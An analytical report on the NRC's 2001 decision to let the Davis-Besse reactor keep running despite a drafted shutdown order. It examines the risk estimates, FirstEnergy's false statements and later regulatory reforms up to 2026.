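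Besides the financial cost, FirstEnergy warned that a shutdown might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation. But these arguments do not explain why Collins changed his mind about safety. The appeals court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC could not consider costs in deciding what adequate protection required. On 21 November Collins was proposing an order stating that he lacked reasonable assurance of that protection. Eight days later he let the plant run. In between, he received a revised risk estimate and a set of commitments that some of his own managers considered nearly worthless. If the new information was that weak, it is reasonable to suspect that something else influenced the decision.

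Collins told the Inspector General that he had never been ready to issue the order, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis for it, and that he had sent it only to put the commissioners on notice. This is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of 21 November, in which he wrote that he intended to issue the order and that FirstEnergy had not justified a delay. The Inspector General found nobody else who had doubted the legal basis.

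The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all five commissioners on 8 January 2003. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003) accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve argued that cost could not have overridden safety, because the expert staff had unanimously agreed that running the plant until 16 February 2002 raised no significant safety concern. He said the NRC considered a company's burden only after it was satisfied on safety.

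Meserve also denied that the NRC had reversed itself. The bulletin had always allowed an operator to justify a later inspection, and the staff had told the commissioners on 21 November that they were still willing to hear such arguments. On this view, the order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a later inspection, and the company succeeded. Meserve had no doubt that the NRC would otherwise have issued the order. He added that no senior official could recall Collins expressing doubts about the order's legal basis, so he and the Inspector General agreed that the NRC could have ordered a shutdown.

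Meserve argued that the inspection results also supported the staff. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate danger. He thought it unfair to judge a decision about cracks by corrosion that the staff did not know about. The Inspector General had not disputed the technical assessment, and had allowed that it might have rested on sound engineering judgment.

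Meserve is right about hindsight. The cavity shows how dangerous the extension turned out to be, but it is not evidence of what anyone was thinking in November 2001. The inspection also confirmed the prediction the staff had relied on, that no nozzle was about to break off.

But the same inspection confirmed what Collins had written in the order, that Davis-Besse was probably leaking and violating its licence. The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than Meserve suggested. All the staff agreed that an accident was unlikely in the next eleven weeks, but that is not the same as reasonable assurance that the plant met its safety requirements. When asked whether to issue the order, three of them voted yes.

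### The missing record

The NRC could not give the Inspector General minutes, an attendance list or a record of the votes for the 28 November meeting, so he had to reconstruct it from interviews a year later. He also found no analysis written that autumn of how much FirstEnergy's measures would reduce the risk.

A draft explanation for the commissioners contained almost no reasoning. Travers, or the staff writing for him, listed the company's five commitments and said that, in the staff's judgment, there was enough information to justify letting the plant run until 16 February. The draft does not explain which information answered the objections in the order.

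In its acceptance letter of 4 December 2001, the NRC promised FirstEnergy a full assessment. It sent one on 2 December 2002 and called the delay an oversight. By then the reactor had been shut down for more than nine months, and the Inspector General was four weeks from publishing his report. An explanation written then is poor evidence of what officials believed a year earlier. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and should have made sure that both sides understood the commitments. He told Travers to prevent this from happening again.

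GAO reviewed the NRC's internal e-mails, notes and briefing slides and reported in May 2004 that nothing in the agency's records supported or refuted the Inspector General's conclusion about money. GAO also could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable, because the NRC had no specific guidance for such decisions and had not properly documented this one. The NRC's own rules required it to keep records detailed enough for outside agencies to scrutinise its decisions.

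The evidence shows that cost influenced the choice of dates. Staff admitted considering it when they set the December deadline, managers cited it as a reason not to demand an immediate shutdown, and the February date fit FirstEnergy's fuel delivery schedule. No surviving document shows that an official accepted what they believed was a serious danger in order to save the company money. The staff most likely wanted to spare FirstEnergy an expensive extra shutdown and thought a few more weeks would be safe.

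That does not establish the Inspector General's finding, because it leaves open how much the money mattered. Nor does it establish Meserve's claim that the staff settled the safety question first, since NRC officials were discussing the company's costs throughout November. Collins could have resolved much of this on 29 November by writing down why he had the assurance he had lacked on the 21st.

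## What evidence did the Davis-Besse decision rest on?

When Collins let Davis-Besse run until February, the NRC staff had strong indirect evidence that the reactor was leaking. They weighed that evidence against a calculation that an accident was unlikely. Parts of the calculation came from FirstEnergy, which had also given the NRC false information about its inspections.

### Did the NRC need proof of a leak?

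The staff had evidence of cracks and leaks at all six sister reactors, and, according to GAO, a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. FirstEnergy's own risk study, which three university nuclear engineers reviewed for GAO, also suggested that leaks were likely. It listed 16 leaking nozzles at five sister plants over 15 reactor-years, or about 1.1 new leaks per reactor per year. If leaks arise independently, a reactor with that rate has about a 96% chance of at least one leak in three years, and will develop about three on average. When FirstEnergy later inspected Davis-Besse, it found three leaking nozzles.

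The licence allowed no leak through the wall of the pressure vessel or its nozzles, but nobody could confirm a small one while the reactor was running. Operators estimate leakage by comparing how much coolant the system should hold with how much it does, and the estimate varies from day to day and is sometimes negative. The licence therefore allowed up to one gallon a minute from unknown sources. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit.

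GAO found that NRC officials nevertheless believed they needed "more direct, or absolute, proof" to order a shutdown. It called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could get that proof only after the shutdown it was supposed to justify. The Union of Concerned Scientists said that an agency with such a standard would probably never issue a shutdown order. The Inspector General had already written in 2002 that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an "unreasonably high burden", and that staff had cited this standard to him as a reason for letting the plant run.

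The commissioners denied it in a point-by-point reply, published by the NRC (2003). They said that an order based on a lack of reasonable assurance "does not require absolute proof", and suggested that the Inspector General had confused two legal grounds for an order. To shut the plant down for breaching its technical specifications, the staff would have had to establish that it was leaking. Collins's draft relied instead on the lack of assurance that the plant was safe, for which a probable leak was enough.

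The commissioners described the law correctly, and the NRC had not waited for proof before issuing its 1979 orders either. But the Inspector General was describing how officials had behaved. The most likely explanation is that some of them applied the stricter test for a licence breach to a decision that did not require it. GAO also concluded that the NRC had set an unrealistically high standard of evidence, although it did not necessarily question the decision itself, given how little the NRC knew at the time.

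### Five principles from a different guide

The staff had no guidance on shutdowns, so they used a guide for judging operators' requests to change their licences. They justified this by finding that the NRC's inspection rules were inadequate. The rules did not require workers to remove the insulation above the lid, so a plant could pass its inspection with undetected cracks in its nozzles.

The guide sets out five safety principles. The table compares the staff's view in mid-September 2001 with the explanation the NRC sent FirstEnergy in December 2002. GAO reported the staff's view, and the NRC (2004) summarised the explanation in its reply to GAO.

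| Principle | September 2001 | December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant meets the requirements for inspecting the lid | Met | Met, because the inspections followed the industry code |
| It keeps several layers of protection against an accident | Not met | Met, because all three barriers to radiation were intact and reliable |
| It keeps sufficient safety margins | Not met | Met, because even the largest cracks found at any plant had left the nozzles well short of breaking |
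| The chance of core damage rises only slightly | Not met | Met, according to the staff's risk estimate |
| The operator monitors the lid and nozzles | Not met | Not relevant to a decision lasting six weeks |

In September the staff had marked three of the principles as unmet because the inspection rules did not ensure that anyone saw all the nozzles. That was still true when Collins made his decision, since nobody had inspected a nozzle since September. GAO found that during the autumn the staff had also come to doubt that the plant met the first principle, which the NRC later denied. The statement that all three barriers were intact makes sense only as an account of what the staff believed in November 2001, because by the time the NRC sent it to FirstEnergy, everyone knew that acid had eaten through one of them down to its lining.

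The guide did not say how to apply the principles, whether any outweighed the others, or what to do if a plant failed some of them. It was also poorly suited to a temporary problem. When the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, criticised the NRC for breaking the principles, the NRC's chairman answered that the guide was for permanent changes to a plant. Yet according to a letter from NIRS (2003), the commissioners accepted in June 2003 that the staff had been right to use it. Much of the later argument about the risk at Davis-Besse arose because limits written for permanent changes were applied to a reactor that would run for only a few more weeks.

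### The calculation

A probabilistic risk assessment multiplies the chances of successive failures to estimate the chance of an accident. For the core to be damaged at Davis-Besse, a nozzle had to break off, leaving a hole two to four inches wide, and then the emergency systems had to fail to keep the fuel cool. The NRC staff estimated the chance of such a break at 0.02 per year, or 1 in 50, and the chance of core damage after it at 0.0027, or about 1 in 370.

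0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The staff estimated that the suspect nozzles added 5.4 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 18,500, to the plant's core damage frequency. Earlier estimates of that frequency ranged from 4 to 6.6 in 100,000, so by the staff's figures the nozzles roughly doubled the risk of core damage.

The staff then had to convert this annual figure into a risk for the extra running time, which was 47 days (31 December to 16 February), or about 0.13 of a year.

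0.000054 × 0.13 = 0.000007

The result is 7 in a million, but the staff's figure was 5 in a million. The engineers advising GAO asked the NRC for its calculation but did not get an answer until February 2004. They concluded that the staff had "rounded off" 7 to 5. Ordinary rounding would not give 5, and the change made the risk look almost 30% smaller. In its reply to GAO, the NRC gave the figure as 5.4 in a million. That would be correct for a period of 0.1 years, but the same document gives the period as 0.13 years. The discrepancy did not affect the outcome, because both figures fall on the same side of every proposed limit, but it suggests that nobody had checked the calculation carefully.

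The first factor was far more uncertain. FirstEnergy had estimated the chance of a nozzle breaking off at 0.00258 per year. NRC staff used the same rates of crack growth but gave FirstEnergy no credit for its earlier inspections, and got 0.034, about 13 times as high. Jin Chung, an NRC risk analyst, then lowered this to 0.02 to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics". The NRC could not give GAO's advisers a fuller explanation. It also had an independent analysis by William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory, but apparently set it aside because it was unfinished. The table shows how much depended on the choice of estimate.

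| Source of the estimate | Chance per year that a nozzle breaks off | Core damage per year of running | Core damage over the 47 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 0.00258 | 7 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| NRC staff, after adjustment | 0.02 | 54 in a million | 7 in a million |
| NRC staff, before adjustment | 0.034 | 92 in a million | 12 in a million |

FirstEnergy's low estimate was seriously flawed because it left out the four nozzles at the centre of the lid. A contractor's analysis had suggested that these nozzles were not susceptible to cracks running around the tube, but all three nozzles that turned out to be leaking were among them. One of the three had the only crack running around a nozzle, and another was beside the cavity.

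The second factor, 0.0027, came directly from FirstEnergy. A national laboratory's study for the NRC gave a similar figure, 0.0025, so the staff had some reason to trust FirstEnergy's number.

### Was the estimated risk low enough?

Under the guide, the NRC would generally refuse a change that raised the core damage frequency by more than 10 in a million per year. It would consider an increase of between 1 and 10 in a million after further analysis. The staff's figure of 54 in a million per year was more than five times the upper limit. Another NRC guide, on relaxing technical specifications, suggests a limit of 0.5 in a million for a single episode. The staff's figure of 5 in a million was ten times that limit, and the correctly scaled figure of 7 in a million was fourteen times the limit. Even FirstEnergy's estimate of 0.9 in a million exceeded it. GAO therefore concluded that the risk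 was higher than the NRC generally accepts.

The NRC rejected both comparisons. It said that 54 in a million was an intermediate figure for the risk of running the plant for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. The extra risk from a few weeks, averaged over the year, was about 5 in a million, within the range the guide allowed. The NRC also said that the limit for single episodes applied to equipment taken out of service and was meant to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours.

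The NRC was right that running a reactor for seven weeks is less dangerous than running it for a year, and that the annual figure does not reflect this. But averaging risk over a year can make a short period of high risk look acceptable. By the same method, a reactor could run for a week at about ten times its normal risk and stay within the limit. The limit for single episodes exists to prevent something similar, though the NRC said it was for extreme cases, and Davis-Besse's estimated risk was much lower than in those cases. If neither limit applied, the NRC had no numerical standard for running a reactor for weeks with a suspected fault.

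The staff had been less confident in 2001. Two undated drafts were written after the meeting of 28 November. In one, NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review*, the staff acknowledged that the risk could be "above the normally acceptable guidelines" but argued that the public would still be safe, because Davis-Besse's large containment would probably hold in the radioactive material even if the core was damaged. The other draft leaves out the admission. According to both, FirstEnergy's own estimates of the risk ranged up to a value that the NRC would not normally permit.

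Officials also disagreed about how much the estimate had mattered. One told GAO that he had favoured the order because the data on cracks were too poor to show that a nozzle was unlikely to break off. Others said they had accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, and another said he had ignored it. The NRC had no rule for weighing a risk estimate against other evidence, so each official could decide how much to trust it.

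### What the calculation left out

The staff considered only one kind of accident, in which a crack ran around a nozzle until the nozzle broke off. They left out lengthwise cracks, which let coolant leak onto the lid. They assumed that the escaping water would flash into steam and leave a dry powder of boric acid, which does not corrode steel. GAO's advisers argued that the staff should have known this assumption was wrong. As the water evaporates, the remaining acid solution becomes more concentrated and more corrosive, and a wet layer can persist beneath a dry crust.

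In 1993 the NRC agreed with the industry that severe corrosion of the lid was unlikely because somebody would notice the leak first, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. After corrosion at French plants, the NRC concluded in a December 1994 memorandum that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had been leaking for six to eight years. The 1994 estimate was therefore roughly right, but in 2001 nobody at the NRC knew when the leak had begun.

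In its defence, the NRC said that leaks at the six sister plants had left only small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion. It also said that acid leaking onto a clean lid does no harm, and that it had understood that FirstEnergy cleaned the lid during earlier outages. This reasonably explains why the NRC didn't expect a hole, but its staff knew that the lid had been dirty in 2000 and could have asked for proof that workers had cleaned it before the reactor restarted.

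In February 2007 the NRC learned of a report that FirstEnergy had commissioned for a dispute with its insurer. According to the report, the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, much of the damage might have happened during the extra time the NRC allowed, and an inspection in December might have found far less. But FirstEnergy had a financial interest in the dispute, and its own earlier investigation had concluded that the damage developed over years. The rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000 also fits that earlier conclusion better.

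The staff also did not analyze the uncertainty in their estimate. GAO's advisers thought the margin of error would have been large enough to make the estimate "of questionable value". A range might have changed the discussion on 28 November by showing managers how little the staff knew.

### What the risk really was

After a serious incident, NRC analysts estimate how close the plant came to core damage. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before Davis-Besse shut down. Other assumptions gave results from about 2 in 1,000 to several times the best estimate. The NRC classes anything above 1 in 1,000 as "significant", its highest category. When it published the preliminary result, the NRC (2004) counted 18 such events since 1979, four of them more dangerous than this one. Those four included the accident at Three Mile Island and a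 1985 loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse itself.

The estimate of 6 in 1,000 per year is about 110 times the staff's 5.4 in 100,000. The hole in the lid accounts for only part of the difference. While Davis-Besse was shut down, FirstEnergy discovered that loose paint and other debris could have blocked the intake through which emergency pumps draw water from the bottom of the containment for reuse. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's figures imply that, with these faults, a medium-sized break had about an 8% chance of causing core damage, compared with the 0.27% that the staff took from FirstEnergy. A newer computer model explains some of that gap, but the faulty equipment explains most of it. FirstEnergy had seemed to promise an extra operator to switch the pumps to the water at the bottom of the containment, but debris might have kept that water from reaching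 them.

The later analysis supports the staff on the narrower question they had tried to answer. It put the risk from a nozzle breaking off at 6 in a million over six weeks of operation, with a range of 2 to 8. It also estimated that a nozzle would break half as often as the staff had estimated. The staff's arithmetic was careless but gave a reasonable answer for the one accident they considered, though the real danger came from faults they had not included.

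A rough comparison of costs shows how much this mattered. An early shutdown would have cost about $26 million. The comparison assumes that an accident with core damage would cost $100 billion on average, counting the lost plant, the clean-up, any evacuation and the effect on other reactors. That figure would be far too high for an accident in which the containment held. The table shows the assumed cost multiplied by different estimates of the risk, with the NRC's later annual figures scaled evenly to 47 days.

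| Estimate | Chance of core damage in 47 days | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff's figure in 2001 | 5 in a million | $0.5 million | Run |
| The same estimate, correctly scaled | 7 in a million | $0.7 million | Run |
| Damaged lid and nozzles, with the emergency systems in normal condition | 77 in a million | $7.7 million | Run |
| All the faults together | 770 in a million | $77 million | Stop |

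On the correctly scaled estimate, stopping the reactor would be worth $26 million only if an accident cost more than about $3.7 trillion. With all the faults included, that threshold falls to about $34 billion. Spreading the risk evenly over time probably understates the danger, because the lid was weakest in the final weeks. The NRC could not lawfully have used such a comparison to decide what adequate protection required. But anyone who weighed the costs in November 2001 would have seen a strong case for letting the reactor run, based on an estimate roughly a hundred times too low.

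### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

The NRC told GAO that any risk assessment assumes the operator has provided complete and accurate information, as NRC rules require. An NRC task force had found that FirstEnergy's answers to the 2001 bulletin were inconsistent with other evidence. The task force said the NRC might have discovered the leaks and the corrosion a few months earlier if the answers had been accurate.

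GAO accepted that FirstEnergy had a duty to be accurate but would not excuse the NRC. The agency knew of several signs of trouble at the plant and could have asked for more information about the lid. It chose instead to rely on the company's word, as a regulator of AI might have to rely on a developer's. The criticism is fair, because the company supplying the evidence stood to lose money from a shutdown. Still, the false answers left a gap in what the NRC knew and also gave its staff a reason to discount the evidence from the six sister plants.

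In April 2005 the NRC proposed to fine FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then its largest fine, for violations connected with the damaged lid, including giving inaccurate information. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would not pursue criminal charges as long as the subsidiary kept to the terms. The subsidiary accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing that the plant could safely run past 31 December 2001. It agreed to pay $28 million, only slightly more than the replacement electricity for an early shutdown would have cost.

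Prosecutors also charged a contractor and two of the plant's engineers, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko. Geisen had managed design engineering, and Siemaszko had been responsible for the reactor's cooling system. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008 of misleading the NRC, and both received probation and fines. A jury acquitted the contractor.

The NRC had separately banned both engineers from the nuclear industry for five years, Siemaszko in April 2005 and Geisen on 4 January 2006. Geisen's ban took effect immediately and relied heavily on a report by the NRC's investigators. He challenged the ban before an NRC licensing board. In *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production* (2006), he complained that the agency had blacked out large parts of his copy of the report, including most of the investigators' analysis.

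In August 2009 the board overturned Geisen's ban by two votes to one, and the commissioners upheld its decision in 2010. The majority found that the NRC staff had not proved that Geisen knew the statements were false. The jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, but the NRC's rule required actual knowledge. When the board ruled, he had already served more than three and a half years of the five-year ban.

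## Has the NRC become readier to order a shutdown since 2002?

After Davis-Besse, the NRC changed its inspections, its training and the way its staff record urgent decisions, but it did not start issuing more shutdown orders. The agency appears not to have ordered any running power reactor to stop since Peach Bottom in 1987, and in 2004 GAO called such orders "extremely unusual". The lack of orders could mean that plants have become safer, that operators now shut down before the NRC orders them to, or that the NRC is reluctant to act.

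### Coloured grades in place of the watch list

The NRC had been stricter with operators after Millstone, and by 1998 it was under pressure to ease off. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of the NRC's budget, considered its regulation needlessly burdensome. By his later account, he threatened to cut the budget by a third. The industry also complained that the watch list depended too much on NRC managers' opinions. That year the commissioners decided that inspectors should judge a plant by its performance and infer from that how well the company managed it. GAO found that the NRC then stopped funding work on a systematic way to make that inference.

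In April 2000 the NRC replaced the watch list with the Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors grade each problem they find as green, white, yellow or red according to how much it adds to the risk. A green finding raises the core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year. The NRC also assigns colours to statistics that operators report, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. It uses the results to place each plant in one of five categories, and inspects the plant more closely as its category worsens.

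The fifth category is for unacceptable performance, and the NRC does not let a plant in it run. A plant belongs there if the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will run it safely, which is close to Stello's reasoning at Peach Bottom. No plant appears ever to have been placed in this category.

Under this system, operators know in advance what a bad grade will lead to, which they did not under the watch list. But a grade can only reflect problems that someone has found. Davis-Besse was in the best category when workers discovered the hole in its reactor's lid.

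### What the Davis-Besse task force left out

An NRC task force studied why the agency had missed the corrosion and made 51 recommendations. It did not analyse the decision to drop the shutdown order. One member told GAO that the task force's job was to explain why nobody had prevented the damage, and that the Inspector General was already looking into the decision. The task force did recommend that staff document such decisions properly and check operators' information more carefully.

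*Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report* (Paperiello, 2002), a memorandum to the Executive Director, reports that a team of senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's recommendations. In one of the two, the task force had wanted the NRC to study how cost, time and radiation doses to workers affected operators' choices about inspecting nozzles. The managers replied that the NRC's role was to set requirements, and that operators could choose how to meet them for economic or other reasons. In the other, the task force had wanted staff to review important industry reports that nobody had formally submitted to the NRC. The managers said that existing rules already determined what operators had to submit, though staff could still read any reports they chose. Collins, who had let Davis-Besse keep running a year earlier, was among the office heads who concurred in the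 memorandum.

Rejecting the study of costs was a mistake. Even where the NRC is not allowed to weigh an operator's costs, it can use them to predict which operators will put off an inspection. FirstEnergy's wish to avoid a second outage was known in 2001, and it gave the NRC a reason to check the company's claims about its reactor's lid.

The NRC did become firmer about inspections. In 2001 it had only asked for them in a bulletin, but in February 2003 it ordered the operators of all American reactors of this general type to inspect their lids and nozzles to a set standard. Many operators later installed new lids made with more crack-resistant alloys, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In that account, last updated in December 2024, the NRC also lists better training and a new system for learning from events at other plants, but does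 not mention the draft shutdown order.

### Safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is the degree to which its managers and staff put safety ahead of other goals, such as keeping to a schedule. In November 2003, while Davis-Besse was still shut, FirstEnergy surveyed its employees and contractors there. About 17% thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems.

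GAO pointed out that regulators in several countries, including Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, already assessed safety culture or reviewed the operators' own assessments of it. The NRC instead relied on signs such as how well a company fixed faulty equipment. GAO objected that these signs may appear only after a plant has declined far enough to break the rules.

In July 2006 the NRC added safety culture to its oversight process. Inspectors now look for common causes behind separate findings, such as a company's failure to fix known problems or employees' fear of raising concerns. GAO reported that if the same serious pattern appears in three consecutive assessment periods, the NRC may ask the company to evaluate its own safety culture. In some circumstances it may ask for an independent evaluation.

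This gives the NRC a way to respond to bad management before equipment fails, but three periods is a long time to wait before asking the company to study itself. At Peach Bottom the NRC could act quickly because witnesses described specific conduct. A regulator that has to infer a company's attitudes from inspection findings will rarely have evidence that clear.

### The instruction for urgent decisions

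In 2004 GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance on shutdown decisions, setting out the process, the safety factors to consider, how much weight to give each, and how good the evidence needed to be. The NRC first answered that its existing guide for licence changes, which its staff had used for Davis-Besse, applied to a wide range of decisions. It then agreed that extra guidance on sudden problems would be useful, and in December 2005 it issued an office instruction, LIC-504. GAO recorded its recommendation as implemented.

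The instruction does only part of what GAO wanted. The 2020 version, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues*, has NRC staff first decide whether a plant needs immediate action, such as a shutdown order, and then compare slower remedies. But this process is an "optional input" to the NRC's separate procedure for issuing safety orders. The instruction gives the factors no fixed weights because the NRC thought they were too different to combine by formula. Staff must document each factor so that the person deciding can see how it affected the result.

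Under NRC guidelines, staff deciding whether to act at once consider whether several layers of protection have been weakened, whether the plant has lost a large part of its safety margin, and whether the total core damage frequency has reached about 1 in 1,000 per year. Other guidelines concern public confidence in nuclear power and the NRC's reputation. An official could use those two to argue for or against a shutdown, since both an accident and a shutdown order can damage confidence.

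The table shows how the risk guideline would have worked for Davis-Besse in 2001.

| Estimate for Davis-Besse | Core damage frequency per year | Compared with the guideline of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate in 2001, plus the usual risk | 9 to 12 in 100,000 | About a tenth |
| The same, before the staff lowered the chance of a nozzle breaking | 13 to 16 in 100,000 | About a seventh |
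| NRC's later analysis, with all the faults included | 600 in 100,000 | Six times |

By this measure the staff would have had no reason to stop the reactor immediately. The guideline on layers of protection might not have given them one either, because they suspected a leak in only one barrier. Collins could therefore have followed LIC-504 and still let the plant run until February.

But he would have had to leave a much better record. Staff must now write down within a month why they did or did not take immediate action. They must tell managers about uncertainties and key assumptions, and consider as many viewpoints as practical. The instruction also warns managers about common errors of judgement, such as favouring the status quo.

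The 2020 revision may make an order harder to justify in two ways. First, it puts the burden of proof on the staff when new information suggests an unexpected hazard at a plant that meets the rules. A cautious official could read this as requiring more than a lack of reasonable assurance, which is enough for an order. Second, it made avoiding unnecessary radiation doses to workers a secondary consideration. FirstEnergy had cited such doses in 2001 when it argued against a separate inspection.

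NRC staff now use LIC-504 as a general tool for urgent questions of risk. In 2021, for example, they used it to decide whether a type of violent electrical fault required prompt action.

### Cracked welds at nine plants

A problem very similar to the one at Davis-Besse arose in October 2006, when inspections at Wolf Creek in Kansas found signs of cracks running around welds on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's coolant at high pressure. The NRC wanted other plants with similar welds to inspect or reinforce them by the end of 2007. Operators of nine reactors planned to wait for refuelling outages in spring 2008.

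The NRC recorded its terms in confirmatory action letters in March 2007. The nine reactors would shut down by 31 December unless the industry could show by detailed calculation that waiting was safe. The operators also agreed to watch more closely for leaks. Industry engineers modelled how the cracks would grow and concluded that a weld would leak enough to be noticed well before it broke. The NRC had a contractor run separate calculations, and in September the agency accepted the spring dates.

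As in 2001, the reactors ran for a few more months without an order. The NRC handled the decision much better, though. The operators had agreed in writing to stop if the analysis failed, and the agency had its own calculations before it relented. This is good evidence that the NRC learned to make such decisions more carefully, but little evidence of whether it would have ordered the reactors to stop if the operators had refused.

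### Fort Calhoun and San Onofre

Two of the best-known long shutdowns since Davis-Besse also began without an order.

| Reactor | How it stopped | What kept it shut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | Planned refuelling, 9 April 2011 | A flood, then confirmatory action letters | Restarted in December 2013 |
| San Onofre 2, California | Planned refuelling, January 2012 | Confirmatory action letter, 27 March 2012 | Never restarted |
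| San Onofre 3, California | Operators shut it down after a leak, 31 January 2012 | The same letter | Never restarted |

In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the Omaha Public Power District was not ready for a severe flood at Fort Calhoun, its nuclear plant on the Missouri River. The NRC graded the problem yellow, its second most serious rating. The company disputed this but improved its defences. In June 2011 the river rose and surrounded the plant. The inspectors had got the company to act before the flood, the kind of early action GAO had wanted since Millstone.

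The NRC was slower to see the plant's other problems. A fire in electrical equipment on 7 June 2011 exposed faults that the agency later graded red, and further inspections found more weaknesses. In December 2011 the NRC placed the plant under its special oversight procedure for reactors that are shut down with serious performance problems. The company brought in Exelon to run the plant, and the reactor restarted after being shut down for about 32 months. NRC staff, not the commissioners, approved the restart after using LIC-504 to check whether restarting with some engineering analyses unfinished would create an immediate safety concern. The company closed the reactor permanently in 2016 for economic reasons.

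The fault at San Onofre was in nearly new steam generators, which Southern California Edison had installed in 2010 and 2011. Steam generators contain thousands of thin tubes that carry hot reactor water and heat separate water outside them to make steam. After a tube leaked in Unit 3, inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating and wearing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The letter of 27 March 2012 recorded Edison's commitment not to restart either unit until the NRC was satisfied.

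In October 2012 Edison asked to run Unit 2 for five months at 70% power, which it said would prevent the vibration. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that this amounted to changing the plant's licence, so the public was entitled to a hearing. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board agreed. On 7 June Edison announced that it would close both reactors, citing uncertainty over when or whether they could run again. The commissioners later set the board's ruling aside because the closure had made it moot.

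Critics and defenders of nuclear power can both use this case. The NRC was too trusting when Edison installed the generators, and its Inspector General found in 2014 that it had missed chances to question their design beforehand. After the generators failed, the agency was slow to decide whether Edison could run one reactor at reduced power, and Edison gave up after waiting eight months for an answer.

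The NRC controlled the restart of both plants as it had at Millstone, using agreements that the operators signed. Neither operator refused to stop, so neither case tested whether the NRC would force an operator to shut down. The cases do suggest that orders are so rare because a company with broken steam generators or a flooded site has little reason to keep running. The hard cases are those like Davis-Besse, where the reactor seems to work and the danger is only suspected.

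### Can the President dismiss the commissioners?

The Energy Reorganization Act allows the President to remove an NRC commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. On 13 June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause. Lawyers for members Trump had dismissed from two other federal boards had already warned that the government's argument put the NRC's protection in doubt, according to Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Allows Trump to Fire Independent Regulators for Now*.

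A year later the Supreme Court largely settled the matter in the President's favour. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices held that Congress could not stop the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected independent commissions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Court did not rule on the NRC, but it counted issuing binding regulations and deciding cases against private parties as executive power, and the NRC does both.

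The President can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision leaves open whether the President can also directly dismiss lower officials appointed by an agency's leaders. This matters for shutdowns because such officials sign the orders. Stello signed the one for Peach Bottom, and Collins was to sign the one for Davis-Besse. If the President cannot dismiss them directly, a president who wanted to keep a reactor running would have to work through the commissioners, who hear of enforcement orders in advance.

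The ABA Journal reported that some former agency officials feared the decision would politicise regulation, including that of nuclear energy. The majority argued that independent agencies often just become more subservient to Congress, and Domenici's threat in 1998 is a good example. But a president can dismiss a commissioner in a day, quickly enough to affect a single shutdown decision, whereas a senator has to win a vote to cut a budget. There is no known case of the White House intervening to keep a particular reactor running, but knowing that it could may still influence the commissioners.

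### Rewriting the rules

Two executive orders had already increased White House control over the NRC. The first, in February 2025, gave the White House budget office oversight of regulations from independent agencies, as the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* explains. This oversight would not normally cover an order to stop one reactor, because such an order is not a regulation.

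In the second, Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, Trump directed the NRC to revise its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also directed it to make its oversight process for running plants less burdensome and focus it on credible risks. The aim was to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

The NRC's main proposal on reactor licensing ran to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In July 2026 the agency also proposed to replace the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. Meanwhile, Democrats in Congress were opposing a bill to scale down an independent committee that reviews reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

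Two Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, wrote the letter of 18 September 2026 that the Senate Appropriations Committee published. They were the senior minority members of the two subcommittees that fund the NRC. They counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and noted that the NRC had "rebaselined" its oversight process. They also asked several questions that bear directly on running plants, including which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make time for the rewrite, what formal objections its staff had filed, and what would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. The letter shows that Congress lacked this information, but it doesn't show that inspections had become weaker.

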